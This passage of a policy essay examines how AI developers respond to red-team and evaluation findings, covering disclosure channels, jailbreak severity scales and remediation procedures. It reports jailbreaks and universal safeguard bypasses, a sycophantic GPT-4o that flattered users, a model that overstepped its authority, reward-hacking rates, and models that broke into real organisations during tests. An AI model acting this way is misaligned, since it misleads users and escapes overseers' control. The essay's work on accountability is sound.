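|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | It was a distinct result about frontier models in one of the 449 reports |
| Trackable findings | 211 | It was adverse and empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks |
| Significant findings | 179 | It met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had fixed in advance |
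| Significant findings without a documented response | 154 | The company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response |

The researchers therefore found documented, adequate company responses to 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14 per cent.

### What counts as a response

The Belfer Center study counts a response only if the company made a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The change must be proportionate to the risk, and the company must have publicly described it and explicitly linked it to the finding.

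This definition is demanding. Suppose the testers who got three dangerous answers about pathogens in 200 attempts were outsiders who published their results. If the company announced that it had retrained its filter because of their report, that would probably count as a response. If it retrained the filter and told nobody, or announced the new filter without mentioning the report, it would have reduced the risk by the same amount, but the finding would still count as having no response. A statement that the company is always improving its safeguards would not count as a response either.

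All 211 trackable findings concern kinds of hazard that developers' own frameworks recognise, so companies cannot easily object that they never promised to control what outsiders tested for. They can still argue that a particular result was not serious enough. For example, a developer may agree that help with biological weapons is dangerous but think that three vague answers fall well below the level at which it promised to act.

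The researchers also found effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 trackable findings, or 19 per cent. Only one case involved binding action, so on the public record, governments almost never forced a company to deal with a problem that an outside evaluator had found.

### What a missing record can mean

A company may have responded to a finding even if there is no public record of it. It may have fixed the weakness quietly to avoid alerting attackers or damaging its reputation. It may have replaced the model before the report came out. Or it may have examined the finding and decided, rightly or wrongly, that the risk was acceptable.

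Developers publish little about some other aspects of safety too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examines 186 release reports by developers and 248 evaluations by third parties, and finds that developers' own reporting on subjects such as bias and environmental impact is sparse, often superficial, and in some areas declining. Those subjects differ from weapons and cyberattacks, but developers that report little about their tests may well do the same with their fixes.

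The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots came too late to be included in the Belfer Center study, but the companies' replies would have been hard to classify. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic described protections it had added after the tests, SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok) said it had strengthened its safety measures, and Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Some of these changes may have fixed what GAO found, but GAO withheld its prompts from the public report, so readers cannot match any change to a particular finding. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories. GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

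Between about 14 and 100 per cent of the significant findings could therefore have led to some kind of fix. If companies quietly fixed a quarter of the 154, they acted on about 35 per cent of all 179. To have acted on half, they would need to have quietly fixed about 65 of the 154, or 42 per cent. That is quite possible, so the study does not show that developers ignore most of what outsiders find.

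The result also leaves out unpublished findings, which the researchers could not count. Testers under contract often report privately, and the developer may fix the problem before release. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI's DALL-E image generators. Outside testers found a class of prompts that got around the defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment. If such cases are common, developers act on a larger share of all red-team findings than of published ones. Developers also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

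Some errors could make the companies look better than they are. The definition requires a company to document a fix, not to prove that it works, so some of the 25 responses may have left the danger in place. Companies also have more reason to announce successful fixes than failed ones.

The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is little public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that others can attribute and verify. This is still a serious criticism, because outsiders cannot check what happened after 86 per cent of the significant findings. A company could often remedy this easily, because it can announce that it has fixed a weakness reported by a named evaluator without explaining how the weakness worked.

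### Why findings meet resistance inside organisations

Public records cannot show why a company does not act on a finding. For *Organization Matters*, researchers at Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming. They recruited the first participants through professional and social networks and asked them to suggest others. The group included red teamers inside technology companies, outside contractors, engineers and managers who did red teaming as part of another job, university researchers, and an expert in crisis management. Most worked with models that produce text. The first two interviews were trials, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. At least two researchers labelled the themes in the transcripts and settled their disagreements by discussion.

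Eleven participants said red teaming begins after developers have built the software, and four said it sometimes begins just before public release. At that stage a company can still add a filter, as OpenAI did for DALL-E. Findings that raise doubts about the basic design are much less welcome, because acting on them could mean rebuilding the product and missing the launch date.

One red teamer described his team's test of weather prediction software. The team produced fake disaster reports, which managers at first thought might help promote the product on social media. The testers then found that they could get into the underlying system and pause the sensors connected to it. He said the managers were furious, ordered the attacks to stop and wanted the "blue team", the defenders, to win. The defenders had no means of fixing the weakness because it was in the system's architecture.

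Another participant recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. A red team that follows such a hint may never document the problem. There would then be no finding to compare with a threshold or to count in later studies of published reports.

Red teamers were often in a poor position to resist this pressure. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team was made up of four part-time interns. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Requiring red teams to report every serious finding would do little to help an intern if a manager decides which findings count as serious.

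Managers can also assume that a fix exists without checking. The crisis management expert said his manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid attacks already documented online, since the engineers would have fixed those. That is a reasonable way to look for new weaknesses, but unless someone else retests the old ones, nobody learns whether the engineers fixed them.

These interviews cannot show how common such behaviour is. The sample is small, the participants' average age is 26, and a few of them worked on specialised applications for shopping, fashion or education. The accounts of angry managers also come from only one side of the argument. Still, late findings are a problem outside China too, since experts told Ofcom about similar difficulties.

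Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a better sequence to NPR, in which developers test, fix and test again before deciding whether to release a model. A company must set aside time for this in advance. Ahmad and colleagues list the key steps of a red-teaming campaign at OpenAI: choosing the testers, choosing the version of the model, preparing interfaces and instructions, and turning the results into data and new evaluations. The new evaluations can show whether a problem returns in a later model. But the list includes no step for assigning someone to fix a problem or for deciding what result would delay the launch.

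### When an outside minimum becomes the target

Several participants in *Organization Matters* did test against an outside standard. The crisis management expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would reproduce them. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a keyword list and discussed only the words on it. The researchers argue that this kind of compliance leads testers to overlook any harm the regulator has not named.

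An engineer at an e-commerce company said that her firm put shareholders first because safety violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single it out. The firm did not want to be the least compliant, she said, but "we'll aim to be the second least". She believed that the safest company would have to give its customers a worse product.

This is evidence against using a list of forbidden words as an external threshold. The company knows exactly what the test contains, so engineers can block those words and leave the model able to express the same ideas in different ones. A limit on outcomes is harder to satisfy in this way. If a regulator requires that no more than 0.5 per cent of malicious actors obtain a working bypass, the red team can try any method, and a filter that blocks only known prompts will probably fail.

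The engineer's strategy also depends on regulators pursuing only the worst offender. Being second worst gives no protection if a regulator checks every company against the same fixed limit. Companies might then do just enough to meet the limit, so it has to be strict enough to be acceptable even if they all do only the minimum.

Even a strict limit on outcomes covers only the dangers people foresaw when setting it. Unless a company also has a rule for other findings, testers may learn that no one wants results beyond those the regulator requires.

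But an outside standard can also support a red team. One participant tested an app that let customers try on clothes and makeup virtually. Early results fell short of the standards for release on Apple's App Store, and she said this brought a lot of pressure. Some of the tests covered ordinary reliability, such as how the app handled a weak network connection, so the case is only loosely comparable to AI safety. But Apple controlled access to the store, so the company could not launch there by persuading its red team to be less harsh.

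Some organisations act without such pressure. One participant's team was developing an AI system for psychological therapy. The participant said that when a user testing it showed signs of distress, the team first offered to talk in person and then arranged for a counsellor to follow up. The team saw this as a duty to people who were helping it. The response required staff who recognised the problem and could call on counsellors, but no numerical threshold.

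### A warning that OpenAI overruled

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied by celebrating hunger. Ofcom had used almost the same danger in its fictional red-team exercise the year before.

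OpenAI released a sycophantic ChatGPT update even though some expert testers had said beforehand that the model seemed "slightly off", as Roth reports in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*. Testers had instructions to consider tone and style, but these did not explicitly mention sycophancy. The company's automated tests did not detect the problem, and a trial with a small number of users had produced favourable results.

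OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy when it prepared the release, so no sycophancy threshold could have determined whether the model was released. The company judged that good scores and satisfied users outweighed a few testers' impressions that the model was "slightly off". Those impressions were barely a finding in the sense used here, because they identified no particular harm and came with no evidence that could be compared with a threshold. A tester looking for sycophancy could have collected examples of the model praising bad decisions and counted how often it happened.

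Users then quickly noticed what the tests had missed, and their complaints prompted the withdrawal. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI could hardly ignore them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI promised changes to training and more guardrails. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that explanation "relatively thin", but was much happier with the longer account that followed, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service failure. Public pressure may have improved the explanation as well as speeding up the rollback.

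In the longer account, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. This addresses the actual mistake, but OpenAI must still judge how serious a tester's unease must be to block a launch. It could make the rule firmer by requiring a short investigation whenever, for example, two expert testers independently report the same concern.

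### Fixes after government testing

Government testing in 2025 produced some of the clearest examples of developers acting on outside findings. That September, OpenAI said that the US government's CAISI had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also said that UK AISI's tests of its safeguards against biological misuse led to further fixes.

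Anthropic published a similar account the same month. It said government testers had found a universal jailbreak in its safeguards, and that it had restructured the safeguards in response instead of just blocking that one method. This is an exception to the pattern in the Chinese interviews, because Anthropic changed the design when a narrower fix would have been quicker.

Neither company described a numerical threshold that the findings had crossed. The developers judged that the weaknesses needed fixing. In the case of ChatGPT Agent, the need was clear because an attacker could take control of a user's session. The institutes also gave the companies technical details in private, so the engineers knew what to repair.

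These accounts meet most of the Belfer Center study's conditions for a response, because the companies named the evaluator and described what they had changed. But the companies are reporting their own successes, which they will naturally publicise because they benefit from a reputation for cooperating with governments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. That is true of these tests, but a few good examples cannot show what happens to a typical finding.

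### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The strongest known response to a developer's own tests came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reuters. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024 had stopped a release, so this case shows that a finding can now stop one. A count of third-party findings would not include it, because OpenAI's own staff did the testing.

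Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity prompted OpenAI to slow the release of the original GPT-6 Astra and add safety testing.

For GPT-6.1, OpenAI seems to have relied on judgement from the start. A model that oversteps its authority does not necessarily reach any of the capability thresholds in the company's framework. OpenAI had said that models with Astra's cyber abilities must meet "a very high standard for alignment", meaning they should reliably do what people intend, but it gave no figure for that standard. It had also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. That evaluation may have had a numerical pass mark, but the public does not know of one, or whether GPT-6.1 failed the evaluation.

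Public pressure may have contributed too. OpenAI made the decision about two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, when another incident with a newly released model would have been exceptionally damaging. This doesn't make the decision less sensible, but it makes it harder to predict how OpenAI would respond to a similar result in a year without such an incident, or if a competitor were about to release a stronger model. A published limit on how often a model may exceed its authority would have made OpenAI's response easier to predict.

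By early December, the security firm Gray Swan had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, it had the lowest rate of reward hacking of any model in the comparison, at 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. It is related to overstepping authority but is a different fault, so the result is encouraging but does not show that OpenAI has fixed what was wrong with GPT-6.1.

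The same tests found reward hacking rates of 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions, so neither developer could have kept the figures private. But none of the laws described earlier sets a maximum rate of reward hacking, so each company can still decide that its own rate is acceptable.

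## What makes a finding lead to action?

Gray Swan could publish its figures but could not make developers respond to them. The Belfer Center researchers conclude that developers would act more consistently if AI had formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Older industries such as computer security and banking already have most of these.

To see what such mechanisms would add, suppose an independent biologist with no contract got the three dangerous answers about pathogens, in 200 attempts, from a model already on the market. A full procedure for her report would have nine steps.

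| Step | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Intake | The report never reaches anyone who can act on it |
| Reproduction | Engineers chase a mistake, or dismiss a real danger after one failed try |
| Severity rating | The developer plays the finding down, or treats trivial and grave findings alike |
| Named owner | Each team assumes that another is working on the fix |
| Deadline | The fix waits for the next model |
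| Signed decision to fix or accept | The company accepts the risk simply by doing nothing |
| Independent retest | The fix stops only the prompts in the report |
| Disclosure | Other developers keep the same weakness, and nobody outside can check the fix |
| Reopening | A wrong result stands after someone discovers that the test was faulty |

### Getting the report to someone who can act

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI at the email address the company gives for such problems. He attached redacted evidence that its model would explain step by step how to build a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers often have no safe and reliable way to report a jailbreak.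 Adam Gleave has contacts at many developers because he runs FAR.AI, which tests their models, but he still finds that companies dispute how serious a problem is, set their own timetables and don't promise to act.

Google relies on feedback tools inside its products for jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found a thumbs-down button and a form for unlawful content, neither of which has room to describe how a jailbreak works. Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long, cross-disciplinary work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Even if Google is right about the time, it can't start fixing a weakness until it knows about it.

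As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports, covering jailbreaks related to biological and similar weapons. The biologist would have to be accepted into the program and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company would then grade her finding by criteria she couldn't see. Anthropic's terms would forbid her from discussing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company had fixed it. If she refused to sign, she would have no safe way to report the problem directly.

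Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the programme after the government's order against Fable 5. That seems plausible, but there is also a better reason for more secrecy in biology. Nobody can patch a published recipe for a pathogen the way a company can patch a software flaw. This justifies keeping the dangerous answers secret permanently, but it doesn't justify hiding the fact that a model gave them.

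The biologist may also have broken the developer's terms of use by asking for such answers. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Companies often offer one for ordinary security research, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may not cover jailbreaks, which many security programmes explicitly exclude. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. A criminal can also claim to be doing research, but a developer can partly address this by protecting only those who report promptly and do not spread what they obtained.

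Someone who cannot get through to the developer might turn to an intermediary. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), based at an American software institute, has accepted reports of software flaws since 1988. It arranges fixes among the affected companies, then publishes advisories. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process, but it still depends on developers choosing to take part.

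### Reproducing the result

Open reporting channels attract many weak reports. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, says that submissions to its platform rose 76 per cent in a year to a record in March 2026, and that about a quarter were confirmed as exploitable. These figures come from a vendor and cover ordinary software, but a developer that invites jailbreak reports should expect to reject many of them too.

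Reproducing a finding is harder with a language model, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If each of the biologist's attempts had an independent 1.5 per cent chance of success, an engineer who made 20 attempts would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no successes (0.985²⁰ ≈ 0.74). The engineer would need about 200 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, but only a few if the biologist's method worked nearly every time. Her report therefore has to state what she did, which version she tested and how often she succeeded. A developer who closes the report as "could not reproduce" should state how many times anyone tried.

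### How bad is it?

In early July Anthropic published the draft severity scale that it had begun with Amazon, Microsoft and Google after the dispute over Fable 5. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets points on four questions.

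| Question | Few or no points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No further than tools already available | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth: how many tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much work turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or one or two tries |
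| Discoverability: how easily can attackers obtain it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public already, or might as well be |

The points add up to a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the developer may raise the level but not lower it. It might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. This rule makes it harder to argue a rating down afterwards, but a developer that scores its own jailbreaks can still start too low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

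A similar calculation for the biologist's finding would depend mainly on what the three answers added. If they matched a textbook, the gain would be zero and her report would be informational. Anthropic also lowers the gain when an attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful outputs. Even a novice could tell which three attempts had worked if the other 197 produced refusals, but would need someone like the biologist to choose if they produced plausible but wrong instructions.

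But the draft covers only cybersecurity and would need changes before being used for biology. Jailbreaks that help experts get its top score for capability gain. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological thresholds are largely about people with little training, so a scale that gave few points for helping them would underrate the risks those thresholds cover.

Anthropic has also listed what Fable 5's filters should block: malware development, sabotage of physical systems, and the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. The filters should allow debugging and, in many cases, the discovery of flaws that other tools can already find. An outsider can use this list to tell whether a bypass has reached something dangerous or only the harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution.

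#### When is a jailbreak universal?

In its June statement on the government's order, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as a method that can "very broadly bypass the model's safeguards" and unblock a wide range of behaviour. Its later post on redeploying the model describes one that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. Neither description includes a number, whereas FAR.AI's experiment required success on more than 75 per cent of requests in a field. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the companies drafting the framework also wanted a standard definition. The published draft partly avoids the need for one because it scores a jailbreak's breadth on a scale. A company that promises to fix "universal" jailbreaks still has to say how high on that scale a jailbreak must score for the promise to apply.

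#### What should follow from a rating?

In the June announcement, Anthropic said it would use the ratings to decide how to respond. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, it committed to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming the severity. It was also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels day and night. It made no equivalent commitment for less severe jailbreaks, so a company could agree that a finding is of medium severity and still leave it unfixed for a year. A useful scale for accountability would attach a deadline to every level above zero.

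The industry has since moved towards a common version. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores four very similar components from zero to three, two for severity and two for likelihood, and combines them into a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak gets the top score for breadth if it works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation without being redesigned. If it scores zero for capability gain, the developer should still deal with it through ordinary policies and security ratings. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the framework grew out of Anthropic's draft.

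Both scales measure gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same behaviour would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but deciding whether a model is safe to release still requires a fixed baseline, because a moving one overlooks the small increases that Raman and colleagues warned could add up.

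Other scales can rank the same jailbreak quite differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI, combines the share of vendors affected (BV), the share of models affected (BM), the share of subjects the method can be adapted to (RT) and the average fidelity of the output (FD):

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

0DIN would give 9.4 out of 10 to a method that worked on every vendor, model and subject with 80 per cent fidelity, but Anthropic would rate the same method CJS-0 if it produced only information that anyone can find online. 0DIN measures how badly safeguards failed, and Anthropic measures how much an attacker gained. Developers need both ratings, but a government deciding whether to suspend a model should give more weight to the attacker's gain.

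None of these scores accounts for where a customer has installed the model. Microsoft, cited by Kumari in *Explained*, says people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data. A jailbreak that makes a simple chatbot write something offensive may let an attacker read customer records if the same model works as an agent inside a company. The developer can rate the jailbreak once, but each business that uses the model has to judge the consequences for its own systems.

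### How banks turn a test into a plan

European finance has the most developed arrangements for owners, deadlines and decisions. In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, a common method for hiring red teams to attack financial institutions as real criminals would. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for institutions that the authorities select, usually at least every three years. A test proceeds roughly as follows:

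1. The bank proposes which critical functions the test should cover, and the authority validates the scope.
2. Specialists in threat intelligence work out who would attack this bank and how.
3. Testers attack the bank's live systems. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test, but the staff who defend the systems do not.
4. The testers report to the control team. The defenders write their own account, and the two sides go through the attack together.
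5. The bank sends the authority a summary of the findings, a remediation plan, and documents showing that the test followed the rules.
6. The authority attests that the test met the requirements.

Detailed rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) require the remediation plan to give, for each finding, the root cause, the proposed fix, the expected completion date, the staff or functions responsible, and the risk of not carrying out the fix. With the date and the responsible staff or functions on record, a supervisor knows whom to ask if the fix is late.

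In the attestation, the authority confirms that the bank conducted the test properly, so that authorities in other countries can accept the test without demanding another. It does not certify that the bank is secure, and TIBER-EU tests have no pass mark. AI developers would be wrong to advertise a similar document as proof of safety.

If the AI developer had to write such a plan for the biologist's finding, it might name the head of safeguards as the owner, trace the problem to a gap in the filter's training data, and promise a new filter within 30 days. If it chose to accept the risk, an executive would have to sign a statement giving the reason, perhaps that the answers matched a textbook. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something similar for disputes about severity. A developer could override an independent expert's rating only with its leaders' approval, and the override would appear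 in published statistics, so a company that did this often would have to defend the pattern.

Deadlines can encourage shallow fixes. An engineer with 30 days to close the report could block the biologist's exact prompts and leave the gap in the training data. One remedy is to set separate deadlines for containing the danger and for removing its cause. The developer might have two days to restrict biological questions and three months to retrain the filter. DORA's requirement to identify a root cause serves the same purpose, since a plan that only blocks the prompts would not address that cause.

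### Checking the fix

Someone other than the engineers who made the fix should run the retest, and it should go beyond the original prompts. Anthropic has promised that when it builds safeguards in response to significant jailbreaks, it will share them with the US government for independent testing. The commitment is useful, but it is voluntary and the test results may stay private.

If testers repeated the biologist's 200 attempts and all of them failed, that would be fair evidence that the model had improved somewhat. But showing that it meets the regulator's criterion in the earlier example would take about 30,000 failed attempts. After a small retest, a developer can therefore honestly say that it has fixed the reported problem, but not that it has met the criterion.

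The retest should also include harmless questions. Without them, a filter that blocks every question about viruses would pass, even though it would also block a medical student's legitimate questions. Once the fix works, the developer can add the attack to the tests it runs on every later model.

### Telling others without helping attackers

The risk that disclosure helps attackers is more serious for jailbreaks than for many software flaws, because one method may work on several companies' models and the companies will not all fix it at the same time. Non-disclosure agreements can make this worse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the agreements in current bug bounties do not clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company about a jailbreak that affects both.

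One proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them on a common scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. Developers would have a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The prompts and harmful outputs could stay secret even after publication, while the public would get a general account and statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. The Frontier Model Forum already has an information-sharing agreement among its members, but outsiders do not know how much the members use it.

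CERT/CC normally publishes a software flaw 45 days after the first report, even if no fix exists. The threat of publication gives companies a reason to hurry. The same rule, if applied strictly to the biologist's finding, could expose a working route to dangerous information. A better rule would be to name the late developer after the deadline and disclose that its model has an unresolved biological weakness, but withhold the method until the weakness is fixed.

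Secrecy also carries risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that researchers without a legitimate channel may post a jailbreak in frustration or to force a quick fix. Anthropic has warned that some might sell one on the black market. Allowing limited disclosure therefore also protects a developer against uncontrolled disclosure.

### When the test was faulty

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed containment failures, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Discloses Hacking Incidents Amid Alarm Over OpenAI Autonomous Cyberattacks*, the models had been told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the connection open. The models treated the real systems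 as part of the exercise.

According to a commentary in SC Media, the evaluation firm Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all traced back to the same problem in one test scenario. A fault that one customer discovers can therefore affect results that others have already relied on. An open internet connection may also distort results, for instance if a model finds an answer online that it was supposed to work out alone.

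The commentary proposes three additions to testing contracts:

- The evaluator keeps a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, its actual network access, and the model and safeguards in use.
- If the evaluator discovers a material fault in an environment that a customer's test used, it must tell that customer, even if the fault came to light during someone else's test.
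- The customer can ask the evaluator to check which of its past runs the fault affected.

Suppose an outside firm retests the biologist's finding and reports no successes, so the developer closes the case. Three months later, the firm discovers that one of its servers had been running a stricter filter than the public product's. If the firm recorded which server handled each attempt, it could tell the developer that, say, 120 of the 200 attempts went through that server. The developer would have to reopen the case, because the remaining 80 failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 4 per cent. Without those records, the firm might have to reconstruct the test from old logs or repeat it.

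These records are mainly for the evaluator and its customer. Readers of a published result need a shorter account of its context, and in 2025 Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards" to provide one. A card would state who the evaluators were, what they tested and by what method, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others could review it. Someone reading that a model had passed a biological test could then see, for example, that the evaluators had four days and no access to a version without filters.

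### What other industries can and cannot teach

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Examples from these fields show why an obligation to respond matters. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but cannot order changes. However, when it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any part of it. A similar rule could apply to AI developers before anyone agrees on a tolerable level of risk. Developers could still reject findings, but each of the 154 significant findings without a documented response would be recorded as accepted, rejected or overdue.

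Food and Drug Administration inspectors leave a company with a written list of problems. The company has 15 business days to reply if it wants the agency to consider its answer before deciding whether to send a warning letter. The agency can follow up with stronger measures, including going to court to have products seized. America's nuclear regulator stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They resemble the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, except that the regulator employs them and the plant's owner cannot end their contract.

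AI differs from these other fields in several ways. A bank has its own reasons to fix what a red team finds, because it and its customers are the likely victims of an attack. The people harmed by a jailbroken model may have no connection with its developer, so the developer has less commercial reason to fix the weakness. Crash investigators start from an accident that has happened, while a red team usually reports a harm that might happen, which a company can dispute more easily. Regulators can ground an aircraft or recall a drug, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Most of the steps after the severity rating are then much less effective, so for such models nearly all of the procedure has to take place before release.

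### Do written records invite lawsuits?

A lawyer might advise the company to write down as little as possible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A signed decision to accept a risk would be especially awkward if someone later suffered the harm it described. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this legal risk gives developers a reason to leave reports unanswered. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability in cases of mass harm, then retreated after a public backlash. This shows that the worry is real, but not that it explains why any particular report went unanswered.

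Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring companies to keep the records, so that a missing record would count against the company, and by protecting part of each record from use in lawsuits. American courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although the parties can still use the facts that investigators gathered. A similar rule for AI might protect an engineer's frank assessment of a jailbreak while leaving the test results available to victims. The rule should not protect the decision to accept the risk, because then nobody would be accountable for that decision.

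Ignoring a finding also protects a company less than it may appear to. If the biologist emails the company and receives only an automated reply, she has a dated record that it was told, while the company has no record that it checked her finding, rated it or had a reason not to act on it.
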